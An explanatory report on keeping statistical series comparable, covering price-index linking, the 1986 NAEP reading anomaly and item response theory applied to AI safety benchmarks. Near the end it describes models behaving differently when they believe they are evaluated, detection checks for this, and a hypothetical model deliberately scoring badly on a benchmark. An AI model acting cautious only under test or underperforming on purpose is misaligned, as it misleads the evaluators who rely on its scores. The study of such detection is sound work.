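
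Testing each change separately shows which one caused a shift. In a presentation on the American crime survey, Langton (2018) reports that in 2006 the agency added new areas, most of them rural, and at the same time hired new interviewers to cover them. The rate of violent crime was 33% higher in the new areas than in the ones they replaced, which could reflect either the places or the interviewers. Later evidence suggests that interviewers can affect how much crime is recorded. During refresher training in 2011, interviewers who had taken the course recorded more crimes per person than those who had not yet taken it.

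In the unemployment survey, two changes affected how long people seemed to have been out of work. Interviewers began to accept answers in months or years as well as weeks, and the computer began to add four or five weeks to the previous month's answer. The second change could not have had any effect in January 1994, because the main survey had no earlier answers from the new questionnaire. Even so, 34.2% of the unemployed in the main survey had been out of work for 15 weeks or more, compared with 29.3% in the parallel sample, which had returned to the old questions. That difference of 4.9 points is close to the full estimated effect of 5.6 points, so the new wording probably accounts for most of the full effect. However, the comparison covers only one month, and the two samples differed in other ways.

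Testers who try changes only one at a time can miss interactions between them. A factorial design avoids this by trying every combination, as METR did when it ran three models on its old and new tasks with both harnesses. If each change has about the same effect in every combination, testers can average the results, so every answer helps measure both changes. To test new prompts and a new grader together, they need only two sets of model runs, because both graders can score the same stored answers.

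## Consumer price indexes and rules for revision

Many statistical agencies alter their consumer price index every year, whereas unemployment surveys may keep the same questions for decades. The index tracks the cost of a basket of goods and services that represents what households buy, and its growth over twelve months is the usual measure of inflation. Shops replace goods and people change their habits, so the basket soon goes out of date. Britain's first list, from 1947, included wild rabbit. Statisticians added tea bags in 1980 and alcohol-free beer and houmous in 2026, according to Grocery Gazette's *Alcohol-free beer and houmous added to UK inflation basket* (2026).

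The weights, meaning each item's share of spending, also go out of date. In an example in the IMF's *Updating CPI Weights and Linking New to Previous CPI Series*, white rice falls from 5.8% of spending on food and non-alcoholic drinks to 1.4% in five years, while brown rice rises from 0.4% to 3.4%. Old weights tend to overstate inflation because people buy less of whatever has become relatively expensive, and a fixed basket doesn't reflect this. The IMF recommends updating the weights at least every five years.

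Yet many payments depend on a continuous series. In the United States, Social Security benefits and income tax brackets follow a consumer price index, as do rail fares, pensions and some government bonds in Britain. A pension fund that has promised to raise payments with prices needs a figure for every year, even when the basket changes.

### Chain-linking and chain drift

Statisticians join the old and new baskets by chain-linking. They price both baskets in the same month, the link month, and let the new one determine all later growth:

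linked index = old index in link month × (new index now / new index in link month)

Suppose the old index stands at 130 in the link month, and the new one starts there at 100 and later reaches 103. Linking applies the new index's 3% rise to the old level, which gives 130 × 103/100 = 133.9. Printing the new index straight after the old one would show a fall of 21%, from 130 to 103. Adding the 3 points to 130 would give 133, a rise of 2.3%.

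Chain-linking ignores any difference in cost between the two baskets in the link month. That suits a price index, which only has to measure change, but people also care about the level of a failure rate. Suppose AI model B fails 13% of an old test and 9% of a new one, and its successor C fails 6% of the new one. The chain-linked value for C is 13 × 6/9 = 8.7%. This reflects the fact that C fails a third less often than B on the new test, but 8.7% is not C's measured failure rate on any test.

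Frequent links can also create a false trend, known as chain drift. Suppose a shop halves the price of coffee for a month and its customers stock up:

| | Month 0 | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of coffee | £1.00 | £0.50 | £1.00 |
| Price of tea | £1.00 | £1.00 | £1.00 |
| Packets of coffee sold | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Packets of tea sold | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Index with a fixed basket | 100 | 75 | 100 |
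| Index with monthly links | 100 | 75 | 120 |

The monthly index uses each month's purchases to measure the price change to the next month. Month 0's purchases cost £20 in month 0 and £15 in month 1, so the index falls from 100 to 75. Month 1's purchases cost £25 in month 1 and £40 in month 2, so the index rises by 60%, to 120. Both prices are back where they started, but the index is 20% higher because coffee had a small weight when its price fell and a large one when it rose. If the sale were repeated with the same purchases, the index would reach 144.

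Updating the weights less often reduces the problem. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/1148* (2020) prescribes annual links for the EU's harmonised price indexes. Statisticians can also use multilateral methods, which compare many months at once instead of only neighbouring ones.

A chain of AI tests could drift too. Tests built from the current model's failures favour its successor, so if developers build every new test this way, each link will add some false improvement. Independent errors partly cancel out, but four links each biased by 1.5 points in the same direction make the series wrong by 6 points.

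### The official US index and its research series

When the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) improves the methods of its main price index, it normally applies them only from that point on. It also publishes a research series that estimates what inflation would have been since 1978 under current methods. *Consumer Price Index research series using current methods, 1978–98* (Stewart and Reed, 1999) introduced this series and compared it with the official one.

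The two differ most before 1983, when BLS changed how it measured the cost of owning a home. The old method counted costs such as house prices and mortgage interest. The new one, rental equivalence, estimates what owners would pay to rent their own homes. *Changing the treatment of shelter costs for homeowners in the CPI* (Gillingham and Lane, 1982) explains that the index was meant to cover consumption, while a house is partly an investment. The change cut homeownership's weight in the index from 25.8% to 13.8%, measured as of December 1980.

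The old house price data were also poor. They came only from sales with mortgages insured by a federal agency, which made up about 6% of the market in 1973, according to Poole, Ptacek and Verbrugge (2005) in *Treatment of owner-occupied housing in the CPI*.

Stewart and Reed give these inflation rates, from December to December:

| Year | Official index | Research series | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
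| 1978 | 9.0% | 7.8% | +1.2 |
| 1979 | 13.3% | 10.7% | +2.6 |
| 1980 | 12.5% | 10.7% | +1.8 |
| 1981 | 8.9% | 8.3% | +0.6 |
| 1982 | 3.8% | 5.0% | −1.2 |
| 1983 | 3.8% | 3.7% | +0.1 |

The official inflation rate fell by 9.5 points between 1979 and 1982, but the research series fell by only 5.7. In 1983 the official rate stayed at 3.8%, while the research series fell by another 1.3 points, a decline that anyone reading the official figures across the break would have missed. Housing accounts for most of the gap. Rental equivalence alone lowers average inflation for 1978–82 by 0.86 points a year, out of a total difference of 1.0.

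Even modest differences build up. From December 1977 to December 1998, prices rose by 163.9% according to the official index and by 141.2% according to the research series. Someone whose income rose by 150% over those years became 5% poorer by the first measure and 4% richer by the second.

Benefits, tax brackets and contracts follow the official figures. Researchers and forecasters use the research series to study long trends, and the Census Bureau uses it to adjust some of its income measures for inflation, according to BLS's *R-CPI-U-RS Homepage*.

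The research series also has weaknesses. BLS could not recalculate everything from the original prices, partly because it no longer had the early records, so it adjusted the indexes for individual categories. For clothing, it measured the effect of a new method over the last six months of 1991 and applied the result to every year back to 1978. Stewart and Reed are usually confident about the direction of such adjustments but less confident about their size. They also left out about a dozen improvements, including a better way of pricing hospital services. Because BLS updates the whole series when methods change again, researchers who cite it need to say which version they used.

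### Preparing users for a new method

BLS prepared the housing change in public for years. From January 1980 it printed five experimental indexes beside the official one, each with a different treatment of housing. Inflation in the year to September 1981, for instance, was 11.0% by the official method and 9.2% with rental equivalence. In October 1981 BLS announced that it would switch the broader of its two official indexes in January 1983 and the narrower one in January 1985. It gave more notice for the narrower index because union contracts and Social Security depended on it. BLS planned to keep publishing figures by the old method for six months after each switch. Poole and colleagues credit this openness for a smooth transition.

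The decision had been harder to reach, because so much money depended on it. The head of BLS favoured rental equivalence in the 1970s, but the Ford and Carter administrations rejected it, partly because of its effect on wages and benefits. Union researchers kept opposing it, arguing that rented homes were older, smaller and less well maintained than owned ones. But by 1981 indexed payments were driving up federal spending, so the government had a reason to want a lower inflation figure.

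Gillingham and Lane argued that BLS should choose the method with the better concept and data rather than guess which index would rise faster. Such guesses were unreliable. Rental equivalence had given lower inflation than the old method over the previous decade, but it gave a higher rate in 1982, the year their article appeared.

Britain's ONS recently replaced price collectors in shops with records from supermarket checkouts and online sales for about half of the grocery market. Hardie (2026), in *Supermarket scanner data bring step change in measurement of inflation*, reports that 300 million price points a month replaced 25,000. The new data show how much of each product people buy and what they actually pay, including discounts for holders of store cards.

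ONS delayed the switch by a year so it could run both methods in parallel. It published its methods and a first estimate of the impact in 2025, consulted its user panels, and released updated estimates in January 2026, before the new data entered the index in March. To isolate the effect of the scanner data, ONS recalculated inflation from January 2020 to June 2025 with and without them, keeping all other methods the same.

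On average, the scanner data lowered the annual inflation rate by only 0.03 percentage points, but the published rate, which ONS rounds to one decimal place, would have been different in 39 of the 66 months. Scanner data raised the rate by 0.03 to 0.04 points in 2020 and 2021 and lowered it by 0.06 to 0.09 points in 2022 to 2024. Lowering every year's rate by the average 0.03 points would have made the 2020 and 2021 figures less accurate. ONS thinks the effect changed direction mainly because of discounts, many of which the old method missed. Shops offered fewer promotions early in the pandemic, which raised the prices people paid, and shoppers later made more use of loyalty schemes.

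ONS did not revise its earlier figures, so until early 2027 each annual rate combines some months of price changes measured the old way with others measured the new way.

### Rules for revision

Several organisations have turned such practices into general rules. Carson, Khawaja and Morrison (2003), in *Revisions Policy for Official Statistics*, a paper from the IMF, recommend that agencies:

- consult users and publish a short statement of when to expect revisions and why
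- announce major changes of method in advance, and normally make them only every four to six years
- carry the new method back several years, and mark a break where they can't
- explain the causes of each revision when they release the new figures.

European rules are similar. Guidelines from CMFB (2007), a committee of European statisticians and central bankers, call for a public announcement of the main reasons for a major revision and its expected release date. Under a 2023 policy, Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, also tells users the revision's likely impact if possible.

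A schedule published in advance helps protect the numbers from politics. If an agency can change its methods whenever it likes, people may suspect that it timed a change to help the government. Carson and colleagues mention a country that gave the IMF wrong budget data, so the IMF based an economic programme partly on false information. They want laws that guarantee the professional autonomy of statistical agencies, so that the people judged by the figures can't alter them.

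Even an autonomous statistics agency may not control when its revisions take effect. Britain's older Retail Prices Index (RPI) uses a formula that falls short of international standards, as the New Statesman reported. The National Statistician kept the formula for continuity and because bonds were tied to the index, and ONS developed a separate index with a better one. The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees ONS, later decided to bring better methods into the RPI itself. Because of the terms of two government bonds, it needed the finance minister's consent to do so before 2030. According to the UK government's *A consultation on the Reform to Retail Prices Index (RPI) Methodology*, the minister refused in order to limit the effect on bondholders.

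Agencies that do revise can keep the original figures available as a separate vintage. Statistics Netherlands' *Revision HICP 2025* (2026) does this for the country's harmonised price index, which has new methods for holiday parks and package holidays. The original figures matter to anyone who studies past decisions. A central banker in early 1980 saw inflation of 13.3% for the previous year, and a historian who used the research series' 10.7% might wrongly conclude that the banker overreacted.

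### Whether to revise the past

The strongest reason not to revise old figures is that people have already paid or received money based on them. If ONS lowered the inflation rate for a past year, pension funds and bondholders could dispute every payment that had depended on it. ONS therefore never revises the RPI, and it revises its main consumer price index to apply a better method only if that is in the public interest.

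ONS also leaves its own mistakes in published figures and corrects only later ones, but BLS occasionally corrects errors in past data. Full Fact's *Did inflation drop last month?* (2025) shows how the ONS rule can create a false trend. ONS reported inflation of 3.5% for April 2025, then found that incorrect road tax data had added 0.1 percentage points. The rate for May was 3.4%, the same as the true April rate, but the official April figure stayed at 3.5% and some news outlets reported that inflation had fallen. On its own, the uncorrected April index would also make the annual rate for April 2026 about 0.1 points too low.

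Revising the past makes trends comparable, but it replaces measurements with estimates, some based on as little evidence as the six months of clothing prices. It also creates extra work for everyone who has used the old numbers. These drawbacks are smaller if the agency keeps each vintage and says how uncertain the new values are. Past payments are also a much weaker reason not to revise when no payments depend on a series, which is true of most AI test results. METR, for example, could publish new time horizons beside the old ones without affecting any contracts.

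An agency that publishes two versions must make clear what each is for. Otherwise, in a dispute over 1979 pay, a union could cite 13.3% inflation and an employer 10.7%. France assigns the roles in advance. According to INSEE's *Harmonised index of consumer prices* (2026), the final version of the national index can't be revised because many public and private contracts use it, while EU rules allow revisions to France's harmonised index.

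## Linking versions of school tests and of AI benchmarks

School testing programmes can repeat some old questions in each new test and use these anchor items to place both versions on one scale, an option that price statisticians mostly lack. Repeating the questions isn't enough if the conditions around them change, as an American reading test showed in 1986.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests national samples of American pupils aged 9, 13 and 17. In 1986 the reading scores of the 9- and 17-year-olds appeared to have fallen steeply since 1984, while the 13-year-olds did slightly better. Rothman (1988) reported in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* that NAEP's staff did not believe the decline, because scores in the other subjects looked normal and neither test publishers nor state officials had seen similar declines on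 their own tests. The staff even considered whether the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger had upset pupils who took the test that day.

The organisers had changed several things at once. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) lists a new definition of the age groups, a single spring testing period for all three ages, and the inclusion of four subjects. A panel led by Edward Haertel of Stanford University found that pupils had taken the test 22 days earlier than in 1984 and had to answer more background questions. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that most of the panel thought such changes had mainly hurt weaker readers, which would explain why the gap between weak and strong readers had widened. One member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, argued that the decline was real and that schools had caused it, partly by teaching less phonics, the link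 between letters and sounds. Haertel answered that curricula do not change that fast.

Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control, but could not estimate the effect of the design changes from the existing data. In 1988 NAEP therefore gave the 1984 and 1986 versions of the test to samples of pupils. Because this overlap run came two years late, it could explain the 1986 scores only if the new version had the same effect in 1988 as in 1986.

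Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) published the analysis in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. They found that scores fell only slightly from 1984 to 1986 at all three ages and returned to the 1984 level by 1988. According to Rothman (1990), in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, they concluded that the steep drops probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. The 13-year-olds' small gain became a small loss in the analysis, so the new version of the test seems to have raised their scores while lowering those of the other two age groups. The remaining dip was still not fully understood, and NAEP left the 1986 results out of its trend report.

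The analysis ended with a maxim that the National Academies' *Setting New Standards* (2017) credits to Beaton: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." The analysis also recommended that NAEP use new questions for long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments. NAEP's *Context Effects* adds that changes in time pressure or in the surrounding questions can cause errors so large that small trends can't be measured.

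An AI model usually receives each benchmark task in a new conversation, so the other tasks can't affect its answer. But a new system prompt or a tighter limit on answer length changes the conditions for every task, including the anchors.

NAEP does not apply the maxim to all its tests. When it redesigned its assessment in 1984, it kept a smaller version of the old design as a separate long-term series, according to the National Assessment Governing Board, which sets its policy. Andrew Ho, a testing researcher at Harvard, explains that one series cannot both track long-term trends and measure current learning, because a test that never changes gradually stops reflecting what pupils learn.

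### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

A pupil's percentage of correct answers depends on the questions as well as on the pupil. Item response theory, which Nguyen and Fithian used to reanalyse METR's time horizons, estimates the two separately. Each test-taker has an ability, θ. Each question, or item, has a difficulty, *b*, and a discrimination, *a*, which describes how sharply the item separates weaker test-takers from stronger ones. The probability of a correct answer is:

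P(correct) = 1 / [1 + e^(−a(θ − b))]

When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. For an item with a difficulty of 1, the formula gives:

| Ability | Discrimination 0.5 | Discrimination 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 12% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 62% | 88% |

In a safety test, the test-taker is an AI model, the items are requests, and a safe response counts as correct. "Ability" means a tendency to respond safely, and a difficult item is one that only the safest models usually respond to safely.

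Analysts estimate all these numbers together from a table of which test-takers passed which items. Test-takers who answered different items can receive comparable ability estimates if the items are on the same scale. A model that passes 60% of a difficult set may therefore rank above one that passes 80% of an easy set.

The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so somebody has to choose them. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves θ − b unchanged, so the formula predicts the same results. Doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving all discriminations also leaves the predictions unchanged. For its PISA school tests, the OECD set the average across its member countries at 500 and the standard deviation at 100 when each subject was first the main focus of the test, as the OECD's *The construction of reporting scales and of indices* explains.

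### How anchor items join two versions

If analysts estimate the items of two versions separately, each version has its own zero point and unit. The anchor items appear in both, so their difficulties show how to convert one scale into the other. The mean and standard deviation method chooses the conversion that gives the anchors the same average and the same spread on both scales:

slope = SD of old difficulties / SD of new difficulties
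intercept = mean of old difficulties − slope × mean of new difficulties

Suppose two versions of a safety test share four requests:

| Anchor item | Difficulty, old scale | Difficulty, new scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| 2 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Standard deviation | 1.118 | 0.894 |

The slope is 1.118 / 0.894 = 1.25 and the intercept is 0.5, so:

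value on old scale = 1.25 × value on new scale + 0.5

An older model had an ability of 1.2 on the old scale, and its successor has an ability of 0.8 on the new one. Converted to the old scale, the successor's ability is 1.5, an improvement of 0.3. Comparing the two numbers without converting them would suggest a decline of 0.4.

PISA uses a related method. It starts by giving the repeated items the difficulties and discriminations they had in the previous round, and freely estimates only those of the new items. In 2022, all the reading and science items and 74 of the 234 mathematics items came from earlier rounds. In two other international tests, TIMSS and PIRLS, each assessment must share 60% of its items with the next, according to *Estimating Linking Error in PIRLS*.

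### Drifting anchors

An anchor drifts when it becomes easier or harder for reasons other than a general change in ability. This can happen even if nobody edits the anchor. *Trend measurement in international assessment surveys*, by cApStAn, a company that checks test translations, mentions spelling reforms, new currencies and changes in what schools teach. New staff in a country may also decide to improve the wording of an old question.

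For AI tests, the obvious cause is leakage. Suppose the fourth anchor request in the example appeared online and developers trained newer models on it, so that its difficulty on the new scale is 0.0 instead of 1.2. The slope becomes 1.89 and the intercept 1.07. The successor's ability of 0.8 then converts to 2.6. Because one of the four anchors leaked, the successor's improvement over the older model appears to be 1.4 instead of 0.3, more than four times as large.

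Analysts can find such an item by linking the versions with the other anchors and comparing the suspect item's converted difficulty with its old one. Anchors 1 to 3 give the original conversion, which puts the fourth item at 0.5 on the old scale. Its old difficulty was 2.0, so it has moved by 1.5 while the others have not moved. In real data every anchor moves a little, so analysts look for shifts too large to be chance. They can then drop the item from the link or treat it as a new item with its own difficulty. In PISA, analysts check all the values carried over from the last round and re-estimate those that no longer fit.

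The more general term is differential item functioning, which means that an item behaves differently for two groups of equal ability. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), a statistical audit of the safety benchmark HarmBench, tests whether an item has the same properties for different developers' models, regardless of whose models are safer on average. The same check would detect drift if the groups were older and newer models.

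### Link error in PISA

Even if no anchor has drifted badly, a different choice of anchors would have given a somewhat different trend. The early PISA rounds estimated this uncertainty from how much the individual anchors had shifted:

link error = standard deviation of the shifts / √(number of anchors)

*Linking Errors in Trend Estimation* tests this formula on a reading test that eight countries gave in 1991 and repeated unchanged in 2001. The study drew 50 random sets of 20 items from the 64 available and recalculated each country's trend with every set. Greece's improvement ranged from 22 to 52 points depending on the items used. The standard deviation across the sets was 6.8 points for Greece and 4.1 for Italy, and it averaged 5.2 across the eight countries. The formula gave 4.2, which was too low for most countries, and the error varied too much between countries for any single value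 to be accurate for all of them.

The formula treats the items as independent, but reading questions about the same passage may all shift together. Suppose 40 anchors belong to 10 passages, and the shifts have a standard deviation of 12 points between passages and 14 within them. The formula gives a link error of 2.9 points, but the correct value is 4.4. An AI test with 40 anchors built from 10 templates has the same problem.

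Moving the anchor items within a test can add to the error in linking its versions. Between 2000 and 2003, PISA changed where its 28 reading anchors appeared in the test booklets. The shifts in difficulty common to all countries had nearly four times the variance of those in the unchanged reading test. The tests also differed in other ways, but the result is consistent with what happened to NAEP in 1986.

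PISA has since changed its method, and the link error now summarises how far the items' estimated properties differ between successive analyses. It also has to cover changes in scoring. Until 2015, for example, PISA marked as wrong any questions that a pupil left blank at the end of the test. Since then it has treated them as if they were not part of the test, as the OECD explains.

The link error can decide whether a country's change counts as significant. Suppose a country's average rises by 8 points between 2015 and 2018, and each average has a standard error of 2.5. These are the results with the link errors that PISA reported for those years:

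| | Standard error of the change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring link error | 3.5 | 1.1 to 14.9 |
| Science (link error 1.51) | 3.8 | 0.5 to 15.5 |
| Reading (link error 3.93) | 5.3 | −2.4 to 18.4 |

The rise is significant in science but not in reading. Anyone who ignored the link error would report an improvement in both.

Averaging over many countries does not remove this error, because they all share the same link. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that reading scores fell by about 14 points across 35 countries between 2022 and 2025. Even with a link error of 3.93, the interval would run from a fall of about 6 points to one of about 22. An error of that size could not explain the decline, but it would leave the size of the decline uncertain by most of a school year, which the OECD estimates at about 20 points.

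### Item response theory and eight safety benchmarks

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied these methods to AI models. Two of the four researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute. The team collected answers from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. Five benchmarks consist of harmful requests, one of harmless requests that look harmful, one of health questions where the context matters, and one of questions that test truthfulness. Each model answered each item once, and each benchmark's own grader scored the answers.

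The researchers fitted the formula with ability, difficulty and discrimination to each benchmark separately. They then applied factor analysis to the 134 models with complete scores, looking for a few underlying traits that explain why scores rise and fall together. One trait explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The researchers called the three traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

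Models that did well on HarmBench also did well on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.89. But both benchmarks had correlations of about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. The evidence for a third trait is weaker, since two traits fit better by one of the statistical criteria, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the secure conclusion.

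They also tested how few items would be enough. An item is most informative for a model that has an even chance of passing it, and its information is:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

An item that a model passes 99% of the time provides about a twenty-fifth of the information of an equally discriminating item that it passes half the time. This is the statistical cost of a saturated test. The researchers selected items using three quarters of the models, then checked whether a short test could predict the full scores of the remaining quarter. They compared it with random selections of the same length:

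| Trait | Error, 25 chosen items | Error, 25 random items | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

An adaptive test picks each item based on the model's answers so far. On some benchmarks, about ten items were enough to estimate the scores, with 18–34% less error than ten randomly chosen items. This advantage shrank as the tests got longer, and at 50 items random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

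These short tests are good enough to rank a large and varied group of models, but they are less suitable for following one developer's releases. An error of 0.047 is almost 5 percentage points, while the difference between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 on harmful requests through Anthropic's API was 1.7 points. The short tests also predict scores only for models similar to those in the study, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that the same items may not stay informative for future models.

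AI benchmarks are also harder to link because they have fewer test-takers. PISA estimates the properties of its items from the answers of many thousands of pupils, but the AI study had fewer than 200 models, including 36 from Alibaba's Qwen family. With so few models, an item can seem highly discriminating by chance. When the researchers split the models into two halves, the 25 most discriminating HarmBench items in one half kept only 38% of their discrimination in the other. Statistical assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 76%. Anchors chosen for their apparent quality could still perform worse on the next generation of models.

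### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

Most AI benchmarks share no items, so anchor items can't connect them. The research group Epoch AI uses the models as the connection instead. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability, and it can compare two models that never took the same benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which resembles item response theory with a whole benchmark in place of each item:

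expected score = 1 / [1 + e^(−slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty))]

Suppose that P is an old benchmark, Q is a new one, and both have a slope of 1:

| | Score on P | Score on Q | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| Model 2 | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Model 3 | not tested | 73% | 4 |

Model 1 scores 50% on P, so its capability equals P's difficulty, which can serve as the zero point. Model 2 scores 88% on P, which puts it at 2. It scores 27% on Q, which puts it 1 unit below Q's difficulty, so Q is at 3. Model 3 scores 73% on Q, which puts it 1 unit above Q's difficulty, at 4. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the actual index also estimates the slopes, and it fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 at its medium setting to 150. If models 1 and 3 had those two values, model 2 would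 be at 140.

The comparison between models 1 and 3 depends entirely on model 2. If leaked answers raised model 2's score on P from 88% to 95%, its estimated capability would be about 2.9, and model 3's would rise from 4 to 4.9. If model 2 deliberately did badly on Q and scored 12% instead of 27%, Q would look harder and model 3's estimate would rise to 5. Epoch AI has many connecting models, so one misleading score distorts the estimates much less. But leakage that helps most newer models on most older benchmarks would not average out.

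Linking also requires enough models to connect the two sets of results. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes about the group, Anthropic adapted the method for internal use with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Too few of those models connect its internal results to the public ones, so its values cannot be compared with Epoch AI's, even though the method is the same.

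Epoch AI periodically updates its data and refits its statistical model. A new benchmark can therefore change the estimated capability of an AI model that nobody has retested, so researchers who quote an estimate need to record its date.

### Anchors for AI safety tests

Applying these methods to safety trends depends on anchors that stay equally difficult. The usual check for drift finds items whose difficulty has changed relative to the others, so it misses a change that all the anchors share. Suppose all four anchors in the earlier example leaked, and each became 0.8 easier on the new scale. The slope would still be 1.25, and every anchor would fit the conversion perfectly. But the intercept would rise from 0.5 to 1.5, which would raise the successor's estimated ability from 1.5 to 2.5. Comparing weather stations with one another fails in the same way if they all change their sensors on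 the same day. Leakage of a whole public benchmark could easily have this effect, so a link needs at least some anchors that developers have never seen.

Changing the grader can also shift the difficulty of all the anchors together, because an item's estimated difficulty depends on both the request and the grader. If a new grader is stricter about partial help, every request that often gets partial help becomes harder, even though its wording is the same. Testers who want to use the old difficulties therefore have to score the anchors with the old grader or rescore the older models' answers with the new one.

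A single scale is also a poor fit for safety. Capability benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, which makes an index like Epoch AI's workable, but the AI Security Institute study found that scores on some safety benchmarks fall as scores on others rise. If all the anchors are harmful requests and the new version adds many harmless ones that look harmful, a successor model that refuses almost everything will do better on the anchors and worse on the new items. Its combined score will depend mainly on how many of each the test contains.

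Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show how much the direction of scoring matters when benchmarks are combined. When they averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, 25 adaptively chosen items reproduced the resulting ranking of models with a correlation of 0.79. The correlation rose to 0.96 after they reversed OR-Bench-Hard so that refusing harmless requests raised the score. The reversed average is more consistent, but it measures strictness, and few people would call a model safer for refusing harmless requests. Linking each trait separately avoids this problem, although each trait then needs its own anchors.

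Evaluation awareness can undermine item response theory's assumption that a model's answers reflect its usual behaviour. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues imitated this awareness by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models received this instruction for every HarmBench item, and others only for one category of harm or when a certain phrase appeared. The researchers looked for improbable patterns of answers, such as passing difficult items while failing easy ones. With a threshold that flagged 10% of normal models, this check caught at least 80% of the cases of selective caution under each wording of the instruction. It caught only 35% of the cases where the model was cautious throughout, because such a model looks like one that is safer.

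A second check compared each model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate for the same model, and it caught 84% of the uniformly cautious cases. The check is less useful for tracking a trend across releases, because a newly released model has no earlier estimate. It therefore can't show that a new model was more cautious in every test than it is in ordinary use. The models in the experiment were also following an instruction, whereas a model that had learned to hide its behaviour might vary its answers in ways that are harder to detect.

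## Version rules, retained models and archives for AI safety tests

Inspect Evals, a public collection of more than 200 tests for the Inspect harness, gives every test a label such as 3-A so that users can tell when it has changed. Under the rules in Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning*, the number goes up whenever a change could alter the same model's score, for example a corrected bug, a reworded prompt or a new scoring rule. The letter changes when only the commands for running the test change, such as when a setting is renamed. Results from 3-A and 3-B are comparable, but results from 3-B and 4-B may not be. The maintainers must also record each change in a public changelog.

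The number for MLE-Bench, a test of machine learning skills, went up twice in a week. On 19 February 2026 the maintainers removed a contest that was no longer available, which made version 3. On 26 February they raised the time limit for each task to six minutes, which made version 4. A tester who ran GPT-4o on version 3 and GPT-5 on version 4 could mistake the effect of the extra time for progress. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* illustrates the problem with these made-up scores:

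| | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5 | 94.0% | 95.5% |

Comparing GPT-4o on version 3 with GPT-5 on version 4 gives a gain of 4.6 points. Rerunning GPT-4o on version 4 reduces the gain to 3.5 points, and running GPT-5 on version 3 instead reduces it to 3.1. Each score has a standard error of 4 to 7 points, so all three gains could be due to chance.

Testers need only the old software to run the new model on the old version, and they can install it from the project's history. But parts of an old test can disappear, as happened with the missing contest.

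Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* treats results with the same version number as comparable. That assumption is safe only if nothing outside the test's code has changed. If a test relies on a hosted grader and the provider changes the grader, the version number stays the same because nobody has edited the test. Inspect Evals leaves any recalculation of past results to the people who use its tests.

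### Grades that depend on other models or on a panel

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the AI consortium MLCommons, uses more than 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). It compares each system with a reference that combines the results of two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. MLCommons chose the two that did best on the benchmark among open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A system is "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many violating answers as the reference, "Fair" if it gives more than 1.5 times as many, "Good" if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many, and "Very Good" if it gives less than half as many. The top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed limit of 0.1% violating answers, as MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains.

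Grading a system relative to a reference cancels out some changes in how safety is measured, but not others. Suppose the reference gives violating answers to 2% of prompts and a new system to 0.9%. The ratio is 0.45, which earns a "Very Good". If new prompts double both rates, the ratio and the grade stay the same. But if a new evaluator wrongly flags another 1% of all answers, the rates become 3% and 1.9%, the ratio rises to 0.63 and the grade drops to "Good". The same drop occurs if MLCommons adopts a safer reference with a rate of 1%. Even a perfectly safe system could not earn "Excellent" if the evaluator wrongly flagged more than 0.1% of its answers.

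MLCommons labels its results by version, and its Chinese benchmark has its own version number, 0.5. MLCommons describes a good grade as relative to accessible models "available today", so grades from different years may have different reference points. It is unclear whether MLCommons has regraded the systems it tested under version 1.0 using a later version.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades companies instead of models. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on safety incidents and military use. The institute also added a reviewer to its panel and changed two survey questions. It printed the earlier grades in a row beneath the new ones without recalculating them.

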